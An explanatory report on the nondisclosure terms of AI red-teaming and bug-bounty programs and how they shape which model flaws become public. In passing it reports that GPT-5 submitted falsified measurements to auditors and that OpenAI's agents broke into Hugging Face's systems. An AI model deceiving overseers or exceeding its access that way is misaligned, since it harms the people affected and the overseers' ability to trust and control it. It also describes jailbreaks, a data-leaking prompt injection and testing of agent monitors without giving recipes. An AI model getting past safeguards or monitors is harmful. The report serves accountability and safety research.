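# Confidentiality terms in AI red-teaming programs and the public record of model flaws

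## How outsiders test AI models and where their findings go

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, let outsiders look for faults in those models, usually before a release and often for pay. This work is called red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, as an adversary would. Computer security teams used the practice long before AI companies did. Many testers sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information, which gives the developer a large say in what others can read about the faults the testers find.

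Users, business customers and regulators therefore depend on findings that they mostly cannot see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by several dozen researchers for independent audits of AI companies, points out that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a negative result. What can outsiders learn about a model's flaws under these arrangements? Should the developer, the tester or a third party decide which flaws become public?

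### What counts as a flaw

A vulnerability in conventional software is usually a mistake in the instructions a programmer wrote. MITRE, the American non-profit that keeps the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities, defines one as a problem that arises from an exploitable weakness and harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A language model has few such instructions. Its behaviour comes from statistical patterns in huge amounts of text, and much of what people complain about, such as biased answers or dangerous advice, breaches no security property. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a broader term, "flaw", for "any unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the design. The developer normally defines that intent and scope, and so has a say in what counts as a flaw. Cattell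 and colleagues propose that an independent panel settle disputes.

In an invented example, a company is preparing to release a chatbot that should never tell anyone how to take a prescription drug above the safe dose. Hana, a pharmacist whom the company pays to test the chatbot, finds a phrasing that gets the instructions anyway in about 30 out of 100 attempts. Her phrasing is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Testers would call it universal if it also worked on many other kinds of forbidden request.

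With a bug in code, Hana could normally list the steps to reproduce it, and anyone with the same version would see the same failure. Here she has a failure rate that applies to one version of the model under one set of conditions. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), on how authorised break-in tests should change for AI, has a table of what a report of such a failure should specify: the model version, the prompt, and the documents, tools and memory available to the model.

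Rates, unlike most software bugs, also raise the question of how much failure is too much. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to let some junk through, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is worth having. Developers will not accept certain other failures even once. Someone has to judge where Hana's 30 in 100 falls.

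A programmer can often close a hole in code with a small edit. Hana's client can retrain the model, filter its answers, limit what it may do, or watch for the bad behaviour, but the rate may then fall from 30 to 2 without reaching zero. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. For example, researchers have made little progress in more than a decade of work on doctored images that fool image classifiers. The paper recommends that testers treat such a weakness as a class, and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability within that class. If Hana's client blocks her phrasing, other ways of exploiting the same weakness may still work.

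The contrast between AI models and other software is easily overstated. Sinha and colleagues bring up Spectre, a family of weaknesses in computer processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which routes traffic across the internet. Neither has a general fix, so the industry blocks known attacks and makes new ones harder. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) also describes a view on which a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it goes through a database or a chatbot. One difference does affect publication, though. Most consumer models run on the developer's own servers, and users cannot see which version they are talking to. Cattell and colleagues note that once the developer has changed the model, the problem can no longer be reproduced. A researcher who waits for the fix before publishing may therefore publish a claim that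 no reader can check.

### Four routes to a model

Hana tests models under a paid contract. A developer picks people for their expertise, gives them access to a model, often an unreleased one, and asks for reports. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red-teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, from expert probing, in which specialists try realistic tasks and score how much the model helps. In one expert probing exercise, specialists tested their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, including harmful ones. The public never gets that version, and OpenAI says its NDAs let it share confidential material with assessors.

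A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reported flaws. Some bounties are open to anyone, while private ones admit only invited or accepted testers. Either way, the developer pays only for the types of flaws it lists, and Hana's kind of flaw is often missing from the list. Piao and colleagues collected the published disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among the policies that addressed AI, 27% covered jailbreaks, 17% covered hallucinations (confident false statements), and 91% covered flaws that breach a conventional security goal. The sample includes many vendors besides the famous developers, and those that spelled out their rules for AI were typically the ones that make models. It covers public policies, so it gives little evidence of what private bounties accept.

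A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that assesses a model or a developer's safety practices, usually by agreement with the developer. METR and Apollo Research are well-known examples. The American and British governments run their own evaluators, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), most evaluators have worked through an API, a connection for sending requests to the model and receiving its answers, so they have seen little of how the company itself uses or guards the model.

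In 2026 some AI developers began embedding outside evaluators, who work within the company with access close to an employee's. METR placed one person at Anthropic for three weeks that March to attack part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In the summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It is disputed how close embedded evaluators' access comes to an employee's. WXPR's public-radio report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) covers the four evaluators that OpenAI took in that November. In it, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that their scopes were very narrow and that only two of them seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist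 yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Anyone can also test a product as a customer would, with no agreement beyond the terms of service. Brundage and colleagues believe that most third-party assessment still relies on public products and public information. These testers haven't agreed to keep their findings confidential, but a company's misuse rules can forbid the prompts a test requires, and the company can close a tester's account or threaten to sue. In March 2024 more than 200 researchers signed an open letter (covered in ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*) asking for a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue, suspend or otherwise punish people who test in good faith within stated rules.

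Testers who get more access to a model tend to have less freedom to publish. A student with an ordinary account can publish what she likes, but she sees only the finished product with every filter on. An evaluator may get an unreleased model with its safeguards off, on terms that the developer has set or at least agreed to. Brundage and colleagues add that such terms are in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees.

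### Where a finding can surface

Some findings go into the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer writes the card and decides what to include. In a questionnaire that appears in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it has the final say over its own cards.

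An evaluator's own report can give more detail than its paragraph in the developer's system card. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* analyses that model's deceptive behaviour in more depth. The model submitted falsified measurements to auditors, for example, though Apollo found deception less often than in OpenAI's earlier o3. Other reports give far less detail. Charnock and colleagues describe a scale of disclosure that runs from nothing public, to a statement that a review took place, to a summary, to a detailed report. In Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its past assessments, the entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 records that Apollo examined a version of the model for alignment risks and "declined to provide any formal assessment".

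A long report can still be incomplete. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of existing evaluation reports, found that most omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the kind of access they had. The Canadian government says in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default, and give enough detail for others to repeat the work where feasible.

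Researchers can also publish their findings themselves in a paper, blog or social-media post, which requires only that they be willing to do so. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, arguing for a better alternative, told ReadWrite that public "gotcha" moments were the only channel with any impact on the companies.

### One finding, followed through

Hana's discovery has to get past several people before the public hears of it.

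1. Hana herself. She may take the bad answers for a fluke, or decide that dosing was not what the company asked her to test, and leave it out. Good testers misjudge things. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts how CAISI's team found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought them useless to an attacker. Further analysis changed their minds.
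2. The staff who receive her report. They can class the flaw as already known, as ordinary error, or as too rare to matter. Cattell and colleagues warn that vendors might reject valid reports on statistical grounds that nobody can verify. Under a bounty, staff can also rule the flaw out of scope, and then she goes unpaid as well.
3. The engineers who fix it. They block nothing, but once a filter has cut the rate to 2 in 100, a manager can think, quite reasonably, that the finding describes a model that no longer exists.
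4. Whoever writes the system card. The card might give the rate before and after the fix, or a single sentence about "medical advice", or nothing. Hana has no vote.
5. The company's reviewers, if Hana wants to write about it herself. Her NDA covers the finding, so she needs permission, and the company can refuse or simply take its time. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, even the outputs of an unreleased model count as confidential.

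If the card omits the finding and the company turns Hana down, the flaw can still come out. After the release, Ben, a graduate student with an ordinary account, finds a similar phrasing by chance. He hasn't signed an NDA, and OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that people who test its released models independently can publish without approval. Ben may still keep quiet because he fears losing his account or thinks a post would teach other people the trick. Or he may choose coordinated disclosure, which software researchers have practised for decades. He would report the flaw privately and publish after a fix or an agreed period, and the company could ask him for more time.

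If Ben never looks, or looks and keeps quiet, Hana and the company know about the flaw but the public record doesn't mention it. A reader of the system card cannot tell whether the model lacks the flaw or nobody has disclosed it.

### Who has the last word on a report

An NDA governs what a person may reveal. It can, for example, stop a tester from telling a colleague that a new chatbot gives out overdose instructions. When an evaluator writes a full report, the dispute is usually over powers narrower than a ban on disclosure.

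A redaction right lets the developer remove specified kinds of information from an outside report. If an evaluator wrote that a company's monitoring missed a third of the test attacks and named the internal software involved, the company could remove the software's name, but the one-third figure would stay. Apollo's terms as an embedded evaluator at OpenAI, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, work this way. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions.

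An approval right is much stronger, since the developer decides whether the report, or its text, appears at all. If the company rejects the same report, the missed third goes unpublished. Anthropic said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* in October 2026 that it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluator firms that are new to it, while firms it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish.

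Editorial control is the author's power to decide a report's findings, wording and emphasis. If the company asks an evaluator with editorial control to change "missed a third of attacks" to "caught most attacks", the evaluator can refuse.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator keep editorial control while the developer holds a right to redact. They would define narrowly what the developer may cut and have the evaluator note any cut that matters to the conclusions. That definition is hard to write because, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, the information labs regard as crucial intellectual property can be the same information that bears on a model's risk. A developer with a broad enough notion of what is confidential could remove the evidence for a conclusion, and readers would have to take the conclusion on trust.

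## What the confidentiality terms say

An organisation like METR can negotiate with a developer over who controls its report, but an individual who applies to a bounty must accept the developer's standard agreement to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic publish only short summaries of these agreements. According to the summaries, the terms are strict about jailbreaks, and Anthropic requires testers to keep quiet even after it has fixed the problem. Both companies have looser rules for people who report ordinary security flaws.

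### Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (March 16, 2026) is a help page with the terms for people who hunt for universal jailbreaks. Participants try to get past Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters that follow a written list of what to allow and what to block. Anthropic gives each accepted participant a set of harmful biological questions and pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that gets detailed answers across them. HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organizations, provides the platform.

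Everyone who joins signs an NDA. A participant may then tell the public that the program exists and that she takes part in it. Unless Anthropic expressly permits it, she may not disclose:

- any jailbreak or vulnerability, "even resolved ones"
- the set of test questions
- details of the classifiers and other safeguards
- information about the models under test
- who else takes part
- anything else related to the program

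Under coordinated disclosure, a finder can normally publish once the flaw is fixed. Under Anthropic's terms, a fix does not lift the duty of confidentiality. Anthropic does not state when the duty ends, how soon it will answer a request for permission, or on what grounds it would refuse one.

The last item on the list is broad enough to cover a dispute over payment. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information to earn money, and it grades the answers with an internal rubric. A participant who disagreed with a rejection would need Anthropic's permission to show anyone the questions, answers or correspondence.

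The program offers less special access than one might expect in return for this silence. Participants get free use of a model and classifiers that match those Anthropic already runs for its customers, so they mostly work on a product that anyone with an account can test. Anthropic says it also sometimes runs targeted rounds on classifiers it hopes to launch, and earlier rounds were mainly of this kind. In August 2024 it offered early access to safeguards it had not yet deployed, and in May 2025 it did the same with new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). A tester who described those systems would have been describing an unreleased product.

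Anthropic has far more freedom with the results than the participant does. It may use, store, share and publish everything she submits in connection with the program, indefinitely and "without further obligation to Participant". That includes what she types into its products, so the terms cover her failed attempts as well as her reports. Anthropic could describe her jailbreak in a research paper without asking her, or never mention it at all.

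Version 1.3 of HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, from July 27, 2026, puts private programs under strict non-disclosure by default. HackerOne advises researchers who intend any form of public disclosure not to join these programs.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of similar bounties, also by application or invitation. The first, described in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), opened on July 17, 2025, for ChatGPT Agent. Starting from a new conversation, participants had to find one prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers. The rule on disclosure was a single sentence: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

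Prompts are what the tester types, and completions are what the model writes back. "Findings" presumably covers the tester's conclusions, and "communications" her messages with OpenAI. A tester who spent weeks on the ten questions and failed would also have findings, so she could not report that the safeguards had held up against her, even though that would help readers judge them.

The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned the series into an ongoing private program, starting with GPT-5.6. About confidentiality, the announcement states only that accepted applicants "will sign a NDA". Since OpenAI presents the new program as a continuation of the old one, the agreement probably covers the same four things, but the company hasn't said so.

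OpenAI's summary is shorter and less specific than Anthropic's. It doesn't list what participants may say, so it's unclear whether they may even mention that they took part. It also gives no end date for the confidentiality and has no counterpart to Anthropic's phrase about resolved flaws. On a plain reading, a finding stays under the NDA whether or not OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

As with Anthropic's current program, the confidentiality terms covered products already on the market, since OpenAI had released both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 before it invited people to attack them. Independent testers of OpenAI's released models don't need approval to publish, so a biologist who got past GPT-5's safeguards from her own account in September 2025 could have written about it, but a colleague who found the same prompt through the bounty could not.

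### The Red Teaming Network

OpenAI's older arrangement for outside testers was a standing pool of specialists. In its call for members, OpenAI (2023) asked for people from fields such as chemistry, law and child safety. It would pay them to test models when needed, in some cases for as little as five hours a year. It told applicants that joining would not in itself restrict them from publishing their research. Their work for OpenAI, however, came under an NDA, and OpenAI warned that such projects often stay confidential "for an indefinite period".

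OpenAI softened this by saying it had "historically published many of our red teaming findings" in system cards and blog posts. It did not promise to continue after 2023, state the number or share of findings it had published, or give members a say in which ones it would publish.

It's unclear whether the network still runs. In June 2026 OpenAI's page still said that applications had closed on December 1, 2023 and might reopen. OpenAI has kept using outside testers since then, but it could do that without the network. The duty of confidentiality doesn't depend on whether the network is active, so someone who tested a model for it in 2024 may still be bound by her agreement.

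### The rules for ordinary security flaws

Anthropic takes a different tone on conventional security flaws, such as a way to read other people's conversations with Claude. In the policy for its public security bounty, dated May 7, 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to disclose what they discover and asks only to coordinate the timing. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, has nearly the same passage. On May 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) also closed a separate reporting program to new submissions and directed researchers to the bounty.

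Researchers may exercise this right only after they have written confirmation from Anthropic. Until then, they must not reveal the flaw or even that it exists. The policy doesn't specify whether Anthropic would be confirming that the flaw is real, that the time has come to publish, or something else. It also sets no deadline for the confirmation, so Anthropic, which claims a say only over the timing, could in principle postpone publication indefinitely.

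HackerOne's standards, which Anthropic tells researchers to follow, fill part of the gap. Each company that uses the platform picks a setting for its program:

- Under the default setting, a report on a resolved flaw becomes public within 30 days of a request if neither side objects.
- Under "mutual agreement", the company has to approve the request.
- Under "disabled", the report stays private.

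As a last resort, HackerOne also lets a researcher publish if a company has ignored her request for 180 days and she has followed up at least every 30 days, unless the program's own policy prohibits it. Anthropic's policy doesn't name its setting, but its demand for written confirmation might well count as a prohibition, and HackerOne lets a program's policy override the general standards. A company can also block publication by refusing the request before the 180 days are up.

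OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty has run on Bugcrowd since April 2023. Researchers must keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release, which the team aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. The rule was in OpenAI's 2023 disclosure policy and was still in the bounty's rules in November 2025. Soon after the launch, Fortune (2023) called the program's code for researchers "very strict", and TechTarget reported that such nondisclosure rules had long frustrated security researchers. OpenAI has since cut its general disclosure policy to a few lines that refer readers to the bounty page.

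Ninety days is a target for OpenAI's reply. The rule doesn't let a researcher publish on day 91 if the reply hasn't come.

OpenAI's policy on CVE entries is less strict. CVE is MITRE's catalogue of software vulnerabilities, in which companies such as OpenAI can assign entries for their own products. In the policy, from November 20, OpenAI (2025) asks reporters not to publicise a flaw while it works on a fix. It promises to keep the report confidential in return, and offers to agree a timeline afterwards. But someone who reports through the bounty can't rely on this, because the bounty's rules take precedence over any conflicting agreement. Few flaws in ChatGPT would get an entry anyway, because OpenAI generally assigns them only for software it distributes, and ChatGPT runs mostly on OpenAI's servers.

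Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, which OpenAI's bounty adopts, every submission is the confidential information of the company that owns the program unless that company's own rules differ. Researchers also assign their rights in the results to Bugcrowd. Bugcrowd recommends coordinated disclosure for new public programs, but the company must still consent, and both sides must agree on a date and on how much detail to reveal.

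On March 25, OpenAI (2026) opened a second public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for AI risks that aren't security holes in the usual sense. For example, an attacker might plant text that takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak private data. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. The announcement has no rule on publication. OpenAI may transfer submissions between its two bounties, so an attack reported under one set of rules might end up under the other.

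Google asks for the least. According to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company asks for reasonable notice before a researcher publishes, and it withholds the reward from anyone who doesn't give it time to fix the flaw. Beyond that, it does not try to control "which issues are disclosed or how", a policy it sums up as "we buy bugs, not silence". These statements come from a blog post about the program, so a researcher would still want to check the formal rules.

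Google also publishes some researchers' reports on its own site. It checks each request to publish there and may decline it, but the researcher remains free to publish elsewhere. For its Chrome browser, Google automatically makes every report public 14 weeks after it closes the bug as fixed. This is the only rule described here that makes publication automatic after a set time, and it applies to a browser rather than an AI model.

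### Jailbreaks fall outside the looser rules

None of these public programs pays for a plain jailbreak. OpenAI writes in its security bounty rules that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and it sends people who find them to a separate form. It also excludes them from CVE entries and from its Safety Bug Bounty, where it suggests that researchers apply to its private campaigns. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty and gives an email address for reporting them. Google also excludes them from its dedicated AI bounty but encourages researchers to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

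In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic then paid for universal jailbreaks. Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security, and the institute found no jailbreak bounty at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu. OpenAI opened its first bounty for universal jailbreaks that same month. At Anthropic and OpenAI, someone with a universal jailbreak can sign an NDA and be paid for it, or report it without payment.

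Suppose Hana, the pharmacist in the invented example, discovers a universal jailbreak in her spare time that gets released models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to answer dangerous questions about biology. The table shows what happens to the jailbreak under the different terms, depending on where she found it or takes it.

| Where the jailbreak goes | Who learns of it | May Hana publish before a fix? | May she publish after a fix? | Deadline | What the public sees |
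|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Anthropic, through HackerOne | No, unless Anthropic permits it | Only with Anthropic's permission | None stated | Whatever Anthropic publishes; Hana may say she took part |
| OpenAI's bio bounty, on the terms of April 2026 | OpenAI | No, under the NDA | No exception stated | None stated | Whatever OpenAI publishes |
| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, on the terms of 2023 | OpenAI | No, under the NDA | No, perhaps indefinitely | None stated | Possibly a passage in a system card or blog post |
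| OpenAI's public bounties, which exclude jailbreaks | OpenAI, if she uses its form for model issues | Unclear; the security bounty's rule is about "vulnerability details" | Unclear | 90-day target, for vulnerabilities | Her own account, if she may publish one |
| Anthropic's security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks | Anthropic, by email | No rule stated for jailbreaks | No rule stated for jailbreaks | None stated | Her own account, if she publishes one |
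| Google's AI bounty, which excludes jailbreaks | Google, if she reports it | Yes, though Google asks for notice | Yes | Reasonable notice | Whatever she publishes |
| No program and no report | Whoever she tells | Yes | Yes | None | Whatever she publishes |

In the last row Hana is an uninvited researcher with an ordinary account, bound only by the companies' usage rules.

The unclear entries depend partly on which channel Hana uses to report. Bugcrowd applies its disclosure rules to every submission on its platform, including those that the company rejects as out of scope. If Hana sent her jailbreak to OpenAI through Bugcrowd by mistake, she could be bound to confidentiality without being paid. Bugcrowd advises researchers who want to keep their right to disclose an out-of-scope flaw to report it directly to the company, which Hana can do through OpenAI's separate form.

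Hana would also want to know whether a company might sue her. OpenAI's safe harbor covers research on model issues if the research follows the bounty's rules, one of which is to keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorises their release. It isn't obvious whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability for this purpose. If it does, Hana would have to accept the same confidentiality as paid bounty participants to be legally protected. Anthropic's Responsible Disclosure Policy has a safe harbor for research that follows the policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of models. Although Anthropic welcomes emails about jailbreaks, its safe harbor doesn't clearly cover her.

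Hana's jailbreak works on all three companies' models, so the obvious step is to tell all three. For security flaws, Anthropic explicitly leaves researchers free to report similar problems to other companies and says it will never try to restrict this. The terms of its jailbreak bounty include no such statement. Participants may not disclose a jailbreak outside the program without consent, and that includes telling Google. OpenAI's NDA over "findings" raises the same difficulty. If Hana found the jailbreak as a participant and strictly followed the published terms, she would have to ask one company's permission before warning another.

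### What only the signed agreements could settle

Everything above comes from the companies' public pages. The NDAs participants sign could be less or more restrictive, and several ordinary contract terms would change this account.

Confidentiality agreements commonly exempt information that is already public. Bugcrowd's standard terms exempt information that becomes public without a breach, that comes from someone with no duty of confidentiality, or that the recipient develops independently. Anthropic's public summary has no such exemption. Suppose Ben, the student with an ordinary account, finds Hana's jailbreak independently and posts it. An exemption would probably let Hana discuss the post, but without one she might not be allowed to confirm that the method works. This question is likely to come up, because one of Anthropic's stated aims for the bounty is to give people a central channel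 for reporting jailbreaks that are already circulating in public.

**Earlier discoveries.** OpenAI asked applicants to its 2025 bounties for a short plan, and some may have had a promising method before they applied. OpenAI hasn't published the wording that determines whether a method developed before signing still belongs to the tester.

**Duration.** Neither company's summary gives an expiry date for the confidentiality terms. A signed NDA might lapse after a few years, last until the information becomes public, or never expire. If a company has withdrawn a model, the duration could determine whether historians ever read the reports on it.

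An NDA may let the signer talk to a regulator, a court or their own lawyer, but the public summaries don't mention any such exceptions. The law might allow some of these disclosures regardless of the contract.

**Penalties.** Under Bugcrowd's standard terms, a researcher who breaches confidentiality can forfeit rewards and face action against her account. It is unknown what Anthropic or OpenAI could do to a participant who published without permission, beyond removing her from the program. The answer matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to break the terms to disclose a serious unfixed flaw.

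The other big unknown is how readily Anthropic permits disclosure, which even the full contract might not show. The ban applies only to disclosure without the company's consent. If Anthropic readily consents once it has fixed a flaw, the practice could be close to coordinated disclosure, but it could also refuse every request and still be within the terms. Participants would know how it responds, but they may not be free to say, since a request for permission and the answer are plausibly "information related to the Program".

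## The case for letting developers decide what is published

OpenAI has explained why it reviews what outsiders write about its models. It argues first that evaluators need material no customer gets to find out what a model can do before launch, and it gives that material only to people who have agreed to keep it confidential. Developers also cite danger to the public, the integrity of tests and their own trade secrets. Some of these reasons can justify much more secrecy than others.

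### OpenAI's policy on outside reports

Under the policy OpenAI set out in November 2025, its staff review and approve publications by third-party evaluators to protect confidential information and catch factual errors. OpenAI lists METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's report on o1 among those published after such a review. It offers to pay every evaluator and says payment never depends on the results.

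OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts along with the policy. Evaluators may use their work for research and academic publication if the use isn't commercial, the text contains no confidential information, and OpenAI has approved it in writing beforehand. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product and the agreement's terms, so an evaluator who thought the terms unfair could not post them.

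The excerpts also contain exceptions that the public summaries of the bounty agreements lack. One ends the duty of confidentiality two years after a disclosure, except for trade secrets. Researchers may publish academic results from a version of a model that OpenAI has released to everyone, but they need approval to publish results from other versions. Evaluators may also make disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided they try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. That exception does not cover a voluntary tip to a regulator. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so a given evaluator may have agreed to only some of these terms.

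In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the post because METR had received sensitive information. METR had used a version of the model with its guardrails off and had read its raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning the model writes before an answer.

The accuracy check has a separate justification. OpenAI pointed out in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the American standards agency, that red-teaming alone doesn't measure how likely a harmful output is or how severe the harm would be. A tester who gets one alarming answer may not know how often customers would see it, and the developer may have data that would tell her. That is a good reason to let the developer comment on a draft, but a weaker reason to give it a veto, since an evaluator can correct an error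 without letting the developer block the report.

OpenAI later described narrower powers. The principles it published in September 2026 would give developers time to fix findings before publication and let them request redactions, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). In October it told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its November terms with Apollo, as thezvi quotes them, are stricter about what Apollo learns from talking to employees. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so.

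### Dangerous findings

Suppose a virologist is testing an unreleased model and gets it to help with a difficult step in making a pathogen. Her transcript contains both a method for getting past the safeguards and the dangerous answer. If she publishes the transcript, nobody can take it back, and the developer may need weeks to retrain the model or build a filter. The developer can also see whether a fix works and whether anyone else has tried the same method, which she can't. It is therefore better placed to decide when publication is safe.

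This argument is strongest in biology, where a single successful attack could do enormous damage and a model's harmful answer stays dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. OpenAI took the risk seriously even with GPT-4, a weak model by current standards. It randomly assigned participants to research biological threats with or without the model and found that the model gave at most a mild benefit. OpenAI published the result, but its submission to NIST listed "non-negotiable security considerations" among the study's main costs.

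The weakest premise is that the developer should decide what is published. The developer knows the most about the fix, but it also has the most to lose from bad publicity, and an independent biosecurity expert could judge the danger of a transcript just as well. How often publication helps attackers is also an empirical question.

### Leaked test questions

A model that has seen a test's questions in training can score well without having the ability, or the good behaviour, that the test is meant to measure. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this is common. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong signs that test questions had leaked into training in roughly half of the 31 models they examined, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that leakage inflates scores more in larger models. A developer that published its list of forbidden biological questions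 might find a year later that its newest model refused those questions but answered similar ones.

This argument supports keeping test questions secret, whoever wrote them. The author is often an outside evaluator who wants to hide the questions from the developer, which could train its models on them. The argument therefore gives developers no special claim to control an evaluator's findings. Evaluators can report that a model gave harmful answers to 12 of 200 secret questions without revealing any of them.

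### Trade secrets and unreleased models

Evaluators who work inside a company can see far more than a model's answers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's embedded evaluators may get source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. A competitor would pay a great deal for some of this. A trade secret also loses its legal protection once it becomes public, so a careless paragraph in a published report could end the protection of something that took years to develop.

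Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that AI companies feared embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Proposed remedies included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from embedding at two labs at once. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, include rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

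A developer can protect its secrets by limiting either what evaluators see or what they publish. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The alternative is to show evaluators the material and restrict the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of an Anthropic risk report. METR says it saw five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark where this private evidence affected its conclusions. Readers couldn't check the evidence themselves, but they could read the judgment of an outside evaluator who had seen it.

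Unreleased models are a harder case. A company has an ordinary commercial interest in announcing its own products, and a flaw in an early version may be gone by launch. That interest normally ends on release day, but some models are never released because the company keeps them for its own work. Thezvi writes that Transluce, another of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, won't be able to share results about internal-only models with the public. If evaluators must stay silent until release, they can never publish what they find in those models.

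### Duties to other people

Developers say less in public about their legal duties, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. An evaluator inside a company might read customers' conversations, a supplier's technical documents or the records of an attack on another firm. The developer may have promised these people confidentiality, and the law may protect their data. The developer cannot set aside those obligations by giving the evaluator permission to publish. OpenAI's contract excerpts accordingly treat information about its customers and suppliers as confidential.

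The argument doesn't work for duties that exist only for the developer's benefit. OpenAI can waive its own NDA with METR at any time, so the NDA's existence can't be the reason METR must keep quiet.

### Access in return for control

The broadest argument is that outside testers get the access they need to find serious flaws in exchange for giving developers some control over publication. Inviting outsiders is mostly voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing report and can't control its publication can invite fewer people, show them less, or invite nobody.

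Suppose an evaluator who is free to publish anything uses an ordinary account, finds 4 flaws and publishes them all. Another works inside the company for a month under terms that let the developer cut her report. She finds 20 flaws, the developer fixes 18, and 8 are published. Users are safer in the second case, and readers learn about more flaws. If the developer let her publish only 2, users would still benefit from the fixes, but readers would learn about fewer flaws than in the first case. Even the 8 could mislead readers if the developer picked the mildest ones.

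METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. Their access grew during the work. OpenAI had first planned only two days, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps. The case is evidence that evaluators fear losing access, but less clearly evidence that developers would withdraw it. Whether they would is hard to test, because invitations that developers never send leave no record.

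### What each reason can justify

Disclosing that a flaw exists is different from disclosing the prompts or steps that reproduce it. The table shows what each argument supports if its premises hold.

| Reason for confidentiality | Withhold the recipe? | Withhold that the flaw exists? | Once the developer has fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to the public | Yes | Sometimes, briefly | The recipe may stay secret, but not the flaw's existence |
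| Leaked test questions | Yes, if it contains the questions | No | The questions stay secret while the test is in use |
| Trade secrets and unreleased models | Only the parts that give away a secret | Until the model's release | Neither, apart from details that are still secret |
| Duties to other people | Only what the duty covers | Rarely | Neither, once the protected details are out |
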